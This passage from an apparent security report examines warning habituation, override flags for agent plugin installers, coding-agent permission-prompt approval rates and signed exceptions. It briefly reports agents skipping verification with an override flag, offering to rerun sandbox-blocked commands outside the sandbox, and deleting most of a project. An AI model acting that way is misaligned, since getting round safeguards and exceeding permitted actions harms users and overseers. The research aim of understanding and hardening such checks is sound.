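Many of the conflicts described so far end with a user seeing a mistaken block or warning. These mistakes may make users less likely to heed correct ones. No published experiment appears to have tested this with override flags, but researchers have studied how people respond to repeated security warnings in browsers and on phones.

### Habituation and other reasons to ignore a warning

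*Habituation* is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from 1970. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it, which they unconsciously compare with the warnings they see later. They pay less attention if a warning matches the model, and their attention recovers if it looks different. The model fades with time, so some attention should return after a break.

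A *habit* is a practised action that a particular cue triggers, such as adding the override flag whenever the word "blocked" appears. Vance and colleagues distinguish habits from habituation because a habit forms when an action is repeatedly rewarded, while habituation requires neither an action nor a reward.

Users may also ignore a warning because they are tired, no longer trust the scanner, or have considered the warning and decided it is wrong. The table applies each explanation to a user whose scanner blocks the example guard.

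| Cause | What the user does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Barely looks at the findings | Attention returns when the message looks different |
| Habit | Adds the flag as soon as "blocked" appears | The user still adds it after it has stopped working |
| Fatigue | Skims everything | Unfamiliar messages get little attention too |
| Distrust | Reads the findings but doesn't believe them | Belief returns once the scanner has been right a few times |
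| Reasoned decision | Checks the finding and concludes that the guard needs its helper process | A different finding leads to a different decision |

The right remedy depends on why a user ignores the warning. Changing how the message looks might help a habituated user, but it would do little for one who distrusts the scanner, and a user who has correctly judged the guard safe needs no remedy. Emotion also plays a part. Indiana University's *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (2025) summarises a study of phone security notifications in which users who felt more irritation than fear were more likely to reject the advice. A false block on a guard seems more likely to irritate users than to frighten them.

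Ignoring a whole class of warnings can also be a reasoned decision. On the imaginary registry of 10,000 plugins described earlier, only one flag in 38 was correct. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, a user spends more than six hours for each malicious plugin found. Someone with nothing valuable on the machine might reasonably skip the checks, but they are worth six hours if they prevent the loss of a company's cloud credentials.

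### Brain scans of people looking at warnings

People don't usually notice their own habituation, so asking them about it is of little use. Functional MRI (fMRI) avoids the problem by tracking changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. A response that shrinks each time a person sees the same picture is a sign of habituation.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with later ones. People habituated considerably less to *polymorphic* warnings, which change their appearance. A second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, gave the same result. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) describes work on the same idea with 25 people in the scanner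 and 80 in a mouse-tracking experiment.

A single session can't show whether attention comes back the next day. For the 2018 study, Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people once a day for five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day, every participant saw 260 images for three seconds each:

- 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each
- 20 warnings in four different versions, such as one with a red background and one that jiggled
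- 20 screenshots of ordinary software, four times each
- 20 new screenshots, once each, for comparison

The participants' eyes paused on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of 19%. Within a day, each repetition of a warning reduced the number of pauses by about 0.25, so the fourth showing got about 0.76 fewer than the first. By the next day's session, held at the same time, participants had regained about 0.37, roughly half of what they had lost, so the loss built up over the week. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

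Warnings that changed held attention better, within a day and across the week. They didn't produce a stronger recovery overnight, although the researchers had predicted they would.

The same group had presented the scanner results a year earlier in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues). That paper appears to describe the same 15 people, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The researchers conclude that habituation is an obligatory response of the brain and not "willful carelessness". The scans are decent evidence that attention falls without anyone choosing it, but they can't show that this is why a particular person ignored a particular warning, because the participants had nothing to install or lose in the scanner.

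*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 22 people saw the same images six times. Their brain response was still falling at the sixth showing. The alarming content of the warnings did little to slow the decline, since even in brain areas that reacted more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, the response fell about as fast for both. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because images shown only once produced stronger activity in nearly every area than the final showing of the repeated images.

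These experiments are small, and nearly all the participants were young people from a university. The warnings also came much faster than normal. In the five-day study, participants saw 160 security warnings in about 15 minutes, more than most people see in months, so it is not surprising that their attention declined.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The second half of the 2018 study was much closer to ordinary life. Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students it belonged to somebody else. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to choose three of ten unfamiliar apps, install them on their own phone and rank them. Before each installation, the store showed the permissions the app requested.

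The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They used a quiz to check that the students knew this list. The store then assigned permissions at random, with at least one forbidden permission among the first three apps each student chose each day. The researchers counted cancelling the installation as heeding the warning.

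Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included. They saw 7,248 permission warnings, 2,695 of which contained a forbidden permission. At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the 55 students whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, while the 47 whose warning kept changing refused 76%.

The published statistical model gives the pace of the decline. For the unchanging warning, leaving out the effect of rest days, it is

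ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.082 − 0.027n

where p is the probability of refusing a forbidden app and n is the number of warnings that the student has already seen. Each further warning cuts the odds of refusing by about 2.7%, which hardly matters on any one day. But the students saw about 71 warnings each, and after 71 steps the formula gives a refusal rate of 54%, down from 89%. With the changing warning, each step cost only about 1.2%.

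About 45 of each student's 71 warnings listed only harmless permissions, so the right response to those was to continue. The experiment therefore partly resembles an install scanner, which shows users serious findings in the same layout as many unimportant ones. It was an easier test in one respect, because more than a third of the warnings were worth heeding, a far higher share than on the imaginary registry.

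Habituation isn't the only possible explanation. Students may have learned that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" effect, but point out that it applied to both groups, and refusals stayed much higher among students with changing warnings. That is a fair reply about the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain the 11-point fall among students with changing warnings, which could be due to habituation, distrust or boredom with the task. Refusing an app also meant choosing another one, which may have seemed less worthwhile by the third week.

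Many of the changing warnings had animations and the ordinary one had none, so another possibility is that they worked because they were more striking. But both groups started at 87%, so the extra decoration doesn't seem to have made much difference when the warnings were new.

Students were more likely to refuse a forbidden app after at least a day without warnings. Their odds of refusing roughly doubled, but this estimate is uncertain and would narrowly fail a conventional two-sided test. The weekend and overnight breaks didn't prevent the overall decline.

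Changing a scanner's messages this way would have a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. A message that holds attention does so whether or not it is correct, so if most flags are wrong, most of the regained attention would go to false alarms.

### From harmless notices to serious warnings

Habituation to false blocks can make users miss real threats only if it carries over from one message to another. This carry-over, called *generalisation*, is most likely when the messages look alike. A single scanner's correct and mistaken blocks differ by only a few words, so habituation would need to generalise very little between them. It would have to generalise further for update notices, progress reports and other programs' warnings to habituate users to the scanner's blocks.

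In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell suggested that people's automatic acceptance of software licences generalises to decisions about safety and privacy. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested the idea directly in *The Fog of Warnings* in 2019, with 600 people recruited online.

1. Participants looked at web pages and classified each picture of Batman as a drawing or a photograph. They believed that the pages were live and might be risky.
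2. After each picture, a small notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue".
3. At some point, a security message appeared in place of the notice. Half the participants got it after the first picture and had seen no notices. The rest got it after the fifteenth picture, when they had dismissed 14.
4. The researchers recorded whether participants clicked through the message, how quickly they responded and how fast they moved the mouse.

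Two of the four security messages closely resembled the score notice, and the other two were ordinary dialog boxes that looked quite different. The percentages below follow from the published odds ratios, and each is based on about 60 people.

| Message | Resembles the notice | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site asks for the user's location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
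| A site asks to install a browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Saving a program | No | 3% | 3% |

A fifth group saw a picture of a yellow duck. Those who saw it late responded no faster than those who saw it early, which suggests that tiredness or being used to clicking did not alone explain why people had sped up. The researchers concluded that habituation to the notice had spread to the messages that looked like it.

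The main result is fairly convincing. The rise for the extension message is uncertain on its own, because Vance and colleagues used a one-sided test and the confidence interval is consistent with no effect. But when the two look-alike messages are combined, the odds of clicking through are about 2.3 times as high after 14 notices, a difference that would rarely happen by chance.

The claim that similarity made the difference is weaker. Few people clicked through the program-saving message, so with 60 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a doubling from 3% to 6%. The messages also differed in content, not only in appearance. Participants who saw the program-saving message late responded about half a second faster than those who saw it early. The paper reports this as no difference, but the p-value of 0.021 would usually count as significant. Some of the effect on attention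 may therefore spread to messages that look different.

The harmless notices came within a few minutes, and the security message followed immediately. The experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts until the next day. It also ended at the first security message, so it didn't show how people respond to a mix of false and true ones.

A 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues is closer to the case of a single scanner. As Vance and colleagues report it, participants dismissed the same dialog box many times in rapid succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third of its earlier level. A user who has often seen a scanner's warning about a helper process may likewise miss a new line about stolen passwords. This work is also useful because it comes from a different research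 group.

*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), a journal paper with the same main title as the 2019 paper, reports three further experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI. Habituation again spread from notifications to security warnings, and the researchers conclude that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect. This is the best evidence so far that generalisation occurs outside the laboratory. But the scanner studies, the app-store experiment and both papers on generalisation come from overlapping groups of researchers, and no independent team appears to have repeated the longer experiments.

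### Browser warnings in everyday use

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that users heed more warnings than the experiments so far might suggest. They measured how often people clicked through the 25.4 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
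| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right. SSL warnings often had an innocent cause, such as a badly configured website, and the browser usually couldn't distinguish these cases from attacks. Users heeded the more accurate warnings most, as one would expect if false alarms weaken people's responses. This pattern is only suggestive, because the warnings also differed in wording, appearance and the harm they described.

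Repetition alone is unlikely to explain why users clicked through 70% of SSL warnings but only 23% of malware warnings. Over roughly five weeks, Chrome installations that showed at least one SSL warning averaged about 3.7 of them, and those that showed at least one malware warning averaged about 2.8. That difference is too small to account for the gap in click-through rates, unless a minority of users saw a great many SSL warnings. These averages also help reconcile the field study with the experiments, because the students in the app-store experiment saw more warnings in a day than these users typically saw in a month, and so had far more opportunity to habituate.

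Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings at a rate 37 percentage points higher than Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but this probably wasn't the main reason, since 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. The look of the warnings probably contributed, as Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". Differences between the two groups of users could explain a few points of the gap. Chrome also made it impossible to click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, which could account for up to 15 points.

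The remaining reason is the most relevant to override flags. By default, Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. This person would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50%, but would see ten in Chrome and click through nine, a rate of 90%. The higher rate partly reflects a different way of counting, but the Chrome user also had to dismiss eight extra warnings about a site they had already decided to trust. OpenClaw's old flag was repetitive in the same way, because users had to pass it at every update.

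The data show some signs of both thought and inattention. A fifth of Firefox users who clicked through an SSL warning unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent, so they were evidently reading the dialog. In Chrome, the most common SSL error also had the highest click-through rate, 81.8%, against 57.4% for expired certificates. Users also responded to it fastest, as Vance and colleagues note, and Akhawe and Felt called this "indicative of warning fatigue". The comparison covers only three types of error, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

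Trust in the source of the content also seems to matter. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied by week from 11.2% to 24.9%. Chrome displayed the warning even when a reputable site had only loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that users then believed the site over the browser. A user who has trusted a guard's author for years may likewise believe the author over a scanner, even after an attacker has taken over the author's account.

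Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, and people who ran Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8% of its malware warnings. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that these users were more skilled. Still, people who install agent plugins from a command line are probably more like these users than like the average browser user.

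The study is a poor test of habituation because it covered only users who shared data with the browser makers, couldn't separate false SSL warnings from true ones, and didn't follow individuals over time. The Firefox SSL figure also comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing a pre-release version.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that its layout steered people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, this raised the share of users who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the design in Chrome 37, the share rose from 37% to 62%. Users therefore ignored the old warning partly because of its design. Some of the improvement may have come from novelty, however, and the figures don't show how much lasted once people got used to the new page.

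### From pop-up warnings to override flags

The findings apply best to a user who runs a plain install command, sees a block and decides whether to rerun the command with an override flag. The block message has a fixed layout and has usually been wrong before, so the user will probably pay less attention to it with each repetition and may overlook a new finding among familiar ones.

How far a user's attention falls depends on how often the scanner blocks something. The example guard's fortnightly updates cause 26 blocks a year. If each block reduced attention as much as a warning in the app-store experiment did, those 26 would lower the user's chance of refusing a dangerous plugin from 89% to 80%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the blocks are two weeks apart, a much longer gap than the students in the experiment had between warnings. Habituation is a more serious worry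 for a developer who installs plugins every day. It could also build up faster if other command-line tools print similar-looking warnings, as package managers often do about outdated libraries.

Using an override flag for the first time takes more effort than a click, because the user has to find out that the flag exists and type something like `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`. That effort might make people stop and think when a button wouldn't. But the command line keeps a history, so the second use may need only a few keystrokes. The Firefox data also suggest that a small extra step rarely stops someone who has already decided to continue.

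OpenClaw's newer procedure requires the user to type the plugin's name to get past a policy warning. Given the 2025 experiments, this looks like an improvement. Users dismiss most messages with a click or single keypress, so habituation to those messages should carry over less to this warning. The advantage may shrink if the policy warns about most plugins, because typing the name would then become routine too.

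None of this research applies well to a user who copies a command from a setup guide with the override flag already in it, or to a script that installs plugins on a company's laptops. Users respond to a browser pop-up after the browser has found a problem, but here the flag grants permission before the scanner runs. People can't habituate to a message they never see, and a better-designed warning wouldn't reach them. For these installations, the danger comes from how the override gets into the guide or script and how long it stays there.

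## How overriding becomes routine at work

Overrides spread through a workplace by copying. Suppose an install scanner blocks the example guard on one developer's laptop:

1. The developer reads the finding, correctly decides that it is a false alarm, and finds a flag that gets past it.
2. A colleague meets the same block and asks for help. The developer sends the whole command, including the flag.
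3. Somebody pastes the command into the team's setup guide, without the reason for the flag.
4. Somebody else turns the guide into a script. New employees run the script and never see a block.
5. The developer leaves. Nobody still on the team knows what the flag is for, and nobody wants to remove it in case the setup breaks.

Only one person in this story assessed the scanner's finding. The others trusted that person, who had checked only one version of one plugin. Trusting a colleague is usually sensible, but here the check was too narrow to rely on for other versions or plugins. A publisher can shorten the process by putting the flag in its own instructions, as the PrivateClaw guide did.

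### Normalisation of deviance

*Normalisation of deviance* occurs when a group departs from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the group gradually comes to see the departure as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan concluded that they were mostly following NASA's procedures, not knowingly breaking them.

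Unlike habituation, normalised deviance is shared by a group, so a new employee can adopt it on the first day, before seeing any warnings.

A run of uneventful overrides is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. On the imaginary registry where 2.6% of flags were right, a user who overrode 20 flags without checking them would have a 59% chance (0.974 to the power of 20) of never installing a malicious plugin. A user who did install one might not notice if it only copied passwords.

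The comparison with the shuttle is limited because the damaged seals were a real sign of danger, whereas most scanner blocks may be false alarms. A team that overrides a false alarm has done nothing wrong, but problems start when it stops checking whether blocks are false.

### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Most of the evidence on agent users concerns permission prompts. People may take blocks more seriously, because a block means a control has found something wrong, while a prompt is only a request for approval. But whether approving a prompt or overriding a block, a user can let something dangerous through by giving the usual response.

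OpenClaw's developers write that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch on "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking. They give no figures, so this is best treated as an informed impression.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automatic check by a language model.

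Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Few of these rules were narrow, since 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

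Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve by reflex. The figure alone doesn't show this, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some things, but they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the prompt did no damage. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

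The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading, but testers who approve everything also get through more prompts, which could explain some of the drop. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want people to do worse than auto mode. Even if developers at work were three times as vigilant, they would miss more than half of such commands.

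### What developers report about themselves

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews suggest several reasons why approvals become routine. One person stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, stopped reading and just tested the result. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect tiredness or a deadline.

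In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable approach if people do what they say. However, 47.7% reported reading carefully, while 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The gap suggests that some people overestimate their own care, though the two groups were different people in different situations.

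Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed developers in August and September and kept 203 of 583 responses after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones. They asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. That headline figure makes the habit look more general than it is, because the share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

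Many developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved some type of action without close review. The share was 61%, compared with 67% among other developers, and the difference could easily be chance. Developers can read a code change at their own pace and return to it later, while a permission prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that hasn't happened yet.

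Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that experienced users watch the agent as it works and interrupt it when necessary, so they rely less on approval prompts.

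Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. That defence is weaker for secrets, or for the 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. These respondents reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of the seven types of action.

Personal habit may also matter more than the task. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as documentation and security work, explained only 2.1%. If people were mainly responding to risk, the activity should have mattered more. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and giving an agent more independence isn't the same as approving its actions without review.

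### When the files are gone

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, mostly from GitHub and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

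Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports. In 31, the user had approved something that the prompt didn't explain well enough for them to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command can execute anything in the script.

Some reports show one protection leading users to remove another. Sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and agents then offered to rerun the failed commands outside the sandbox. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated offers like these push users to turn the sandbox off entirely. In another case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

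The reports can't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk. It contributed to 28% of them, but about a quarter of Claude Code sessions run without prompts. If that holds for all sessions, automatic approval would appear in roughly the same share of reports even if prompts made no difference. The comparison is crude because the two figures cover different products and periods, but it does show why 80 reports aren't enough to prove that approving by hand is safer, especially when people approve nearly every prompt.

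### Suppressed warnings and skipped commit checks

Programmers could silence their tools long before they had AI agents. A code checker that looks for likely bugs usually lets a developer suppress a warning with an annotation beside the code or with a configuration setting. *Quieting the Static* (2023) examined how Java projects suppress warnings from two such checkers, FindBugs and SpotBugs. Developers could suppress almost any warning, but a typical project suppressed only a small portion of the bug patterns that the tools look for. Configuration settings usually covered larger groups of warnings than annotations did.

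This study shows that people who can silence a tool don't always silence all of it. It doesn't establish whether the suppressed warnings were wrong, but the form of the exception probably matters. An annotation stays next to the code it exempts, where a later developer can question it, while an override flag in an installation script isn't linked to the finding that somebody once judged harmless.

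Git, the program that most developers use to record changes to their code, can run checks before it accepts a change, for instance to catch a password left in a file. Developers can get past a check that wrongly blocks a change by adding `--no-verify` to the command, but this skips all the other checks too. Git doesn't record the use of this option in the project's history, so researchers can't count skipped checks by reading public projects, and good figures are scarce.

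Agents may also pass override flags that they find in error messages or guides. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent retried a failed deployment check with a flag to skip verification.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

The best measurements of overriding come from medicine. When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose, or a harmful interaction with another drug. The doctor can usually override the alert. Hospitals keep the alerts and the patients' records, so reviewers can later judge whether each override was right.

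*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. Most allergy overrides were appropriate, while the share of appropriate drug interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%.

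*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts in the study and recorded no reason for 37.7%, though they may have had reasons they didn't enter.

Three studies show that the override rate is a poor predictor of the quality of the decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in US primary care. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs and kidney function. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covers an emergency department in Seoul.

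| Alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, US primary care | 60% | 68.2% of 496 |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% of 289 |
| Mostly dose and kidney alerts, Seoul emergency department | 92.9% | 95.8% of 355 |

The doctors in Seoul had the highest override rate and were right most often, so ranking the three studies from lowest override rate to highest would put the best decisions last. The studies aren't strictly comparable, because the US reviewers sampled the doctors with the highest override rates, and Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode.

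The kidney study also has some evidence that overriding becomes routine. Doctors who had triggered 20 or fewer kidney alerts overrode 70% on average, compared with 90.5% for the 40 doctors who had triggered more. Repeated exposure may have made those 40 dismissive, or more of the alerts may have been wrong for their patients.

Inappropriate overrides can hurt people. In the US study, 34 of the 158 inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and others risked heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. These were risks rather than recorded injuries. An intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues, included in Poly and colleagues' review, found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of this sixfold difference might reflect sicker patients, but it suggests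 that the reviewers' judgements reflected real differences in danger to patients.

Doctors have advantages that most plugin users lack. They are trained to assess the danger, know the patient and can monitor the result. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons they gave for overriding an alert. Unlike doctors, plugin users also face attackers, who can design a malicious plugin to trigger the same finding as a popular guard, so that the warning looks like a familiar false alarm.

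### When ignoring warnings makes sense

Perhaps people override because it is the sensible thing to do. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who reject security advice are often making a better calculation than the experts who give it. Advice costs effort every day and for everyone, while its benefit is limited to the harm it prevents among the few who would have become victims. It is worth following only if

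cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim, with both sides covering the same period.

Herley gives the example of an attack that catches 1% of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. The average loss is a tenth of an hour per user per year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley also discusses browser warnings about website certificates. Almost all of these warnings were false alarms, and Herley knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

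Permission prompts can fail the same test. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and needs five seconds to read each one properly, reading them takes about eight minutes a day, or 33 hours over 240 working days. If careful reading stopped half of the dangerous commands, it would save time overall only if those commands would otherwise lose the developer more than 67 hours a year. A developer who works on copies of public code will probably never lose that much time, but an agent that can reach a production database could do that much damage in an afternoon. Among the reports by Zhong and colleagues in which the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully undone.

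Herley's argument explains a lot of overriding, and calling users lazy is a poor response to it. But the argument is weaker for agent toolchains in three ways.

Much of the harm from skipping a check can fall on other people. Herley noted that banks usually covered their customers' losses, which made it rational for customers not to bother with security precautions. A developer whose agent leaks a company's credentials likewise bears only part of the harm, so skipping the check may make sense for the developer even when it is bad for the company and its customers.

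Attackers also respond to what users do. Herley observed that criminals avoided certificates that would trigger a warning and preferred to use none. The warnings may therefore have been nearly always false partly because they deterred attackers. If everyone overrode a scanner's blocks, attackers would no longer need to evade it, and more of its blocks would be correct.

The argument justifies spending little effort on each warning, but it doesn't justify using the broadest override available, since a permanent exception for one release would save more time. People may use the broad override because the tool doesn't offer a narrow one, or because the error message mentions it.

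### Why a high override rate proves so little

A careful user and a careless one can have almost the same override rate. Let q be the share of blocks that are correct, t the share of correct blocks that users override, and f the share of false blocks that they override. The overall override rate is

q·t + (1 − q)·f

On the imaginary registry, 2.6% of blocks are correct (q = 0.026). A perfect judge would override only the false blocks, which are 97.4% of the total, while the rate for a user who overrides everything unread is 100%. A company could easily miss that difference of 2.6 percentage points in its logs. A user could also reach 97.4% by overriding that share of blocks at random, and would then let through about 25 of every 26 malicious plugins.

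The Seoul study shows the same problem with real decisions. Park and colleagues classified 382 alerts:

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was irrelevant | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Reviewers judged 353 of the doctors' 382 responses (92.4%) appropriate. Overriding every alert without reading it would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7%, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant, but it would have meant missing all 28 that mattered.

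The doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and only 2% of the irrelevant ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent. But they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%), a serious failure that doesn't show in the overall figures. The 54% is a rough estimate because the numbers are small and the reviewers agreed only fairly well about which responses were appropriate.

To tell whether people override warnings out of judgement or carelessness, an organisation has to know which warnings were correct. Hospitals can check by reviewing a sample of records afterwards. Anthropic planted a command that was certain to be dangerous, and testers approved it 86.4% of the time, which is much stronger evidence of inattention than their 97% approval rate for all prompts. A company could test its override flags by placing a harmless imitation of a malicious plugin in an internal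 registry and counting how many employees install it after the scanner flags it. It would need to count scripted installations separately.

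## How signed exceptions work and where they fail

A signed exception is narrower than an override flag because it specifies the exact files, the rule they may break, the machines where the permission applies and the date it ends. OpenClaw's old override flag had none of these limits, and anyone could pass it again the next day.

Many security products already have unsigned exceptions with some of these limits. JFrog's *Ignore Advanced Security Violations* describes rules that ignore a single finding or file path in one artifact or build. Tenable's vulnerability scanner lets a user limit an exception to one machine or time period, but according to Tenable's *Plugin Rules*, leaving the host box blank applies the exception to every machine. A safer format would reject a record with a blank field.

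### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file or folder. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible. A signer creates a *digital signature* for a message using a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key signed that exact message. If the message contains a plugin's hash, the signature ties the signer to one particular set of files.

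Hashes are useful even without signatures. In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe how their company, Workloft, recorded hashes for 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages. A daily check takes about six seconds and reports any differences. It gave the right answer in all ten test cases, including one in which nothing had changed and one in which the company's existing scan missed a single line added to a skill's instructions. But a hash check can't show whether a change is harmful, and it is only as trustworthy as its list of hashes.

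The `sign` command in Openclaw Signet, a skill that claims to sign other skills, stores hashes in a local file and uses no private key. According to ClawHub's *Openclaw Signet* page, later checks can accept the wrong files if somebody alters the list of hashes or creates it after an attack. With a real signature, an attacker would also need the private key to change the list undetected.

### An exception for the example guard

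Suppose a company's scanner parses code well enough to ignore the example guard's stored attack patterns. It then reports one critical finding for version 1.0.0 of the guard, because the guard starts a process. The developer who wants the guard asks for an exception instead of overriding the block.

A reviewer reads the code around the call to find out whether it always starts the same helper, whether the helper comes with the package, and whether the guard passes suspicious commands to it without using a shell that could run them. The reviewer also has to examine the helper itself, because a harmless-looking call can start a harmful program. If the code is acceptable, an authorised signer issues this record:

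| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | example-guard 1.0.0, SHA-256 hash `9f2c…a71e` | Excludes other releases and altered copies |
| Rule | `starts-process`, version 3 | Keeps every other rule in force |
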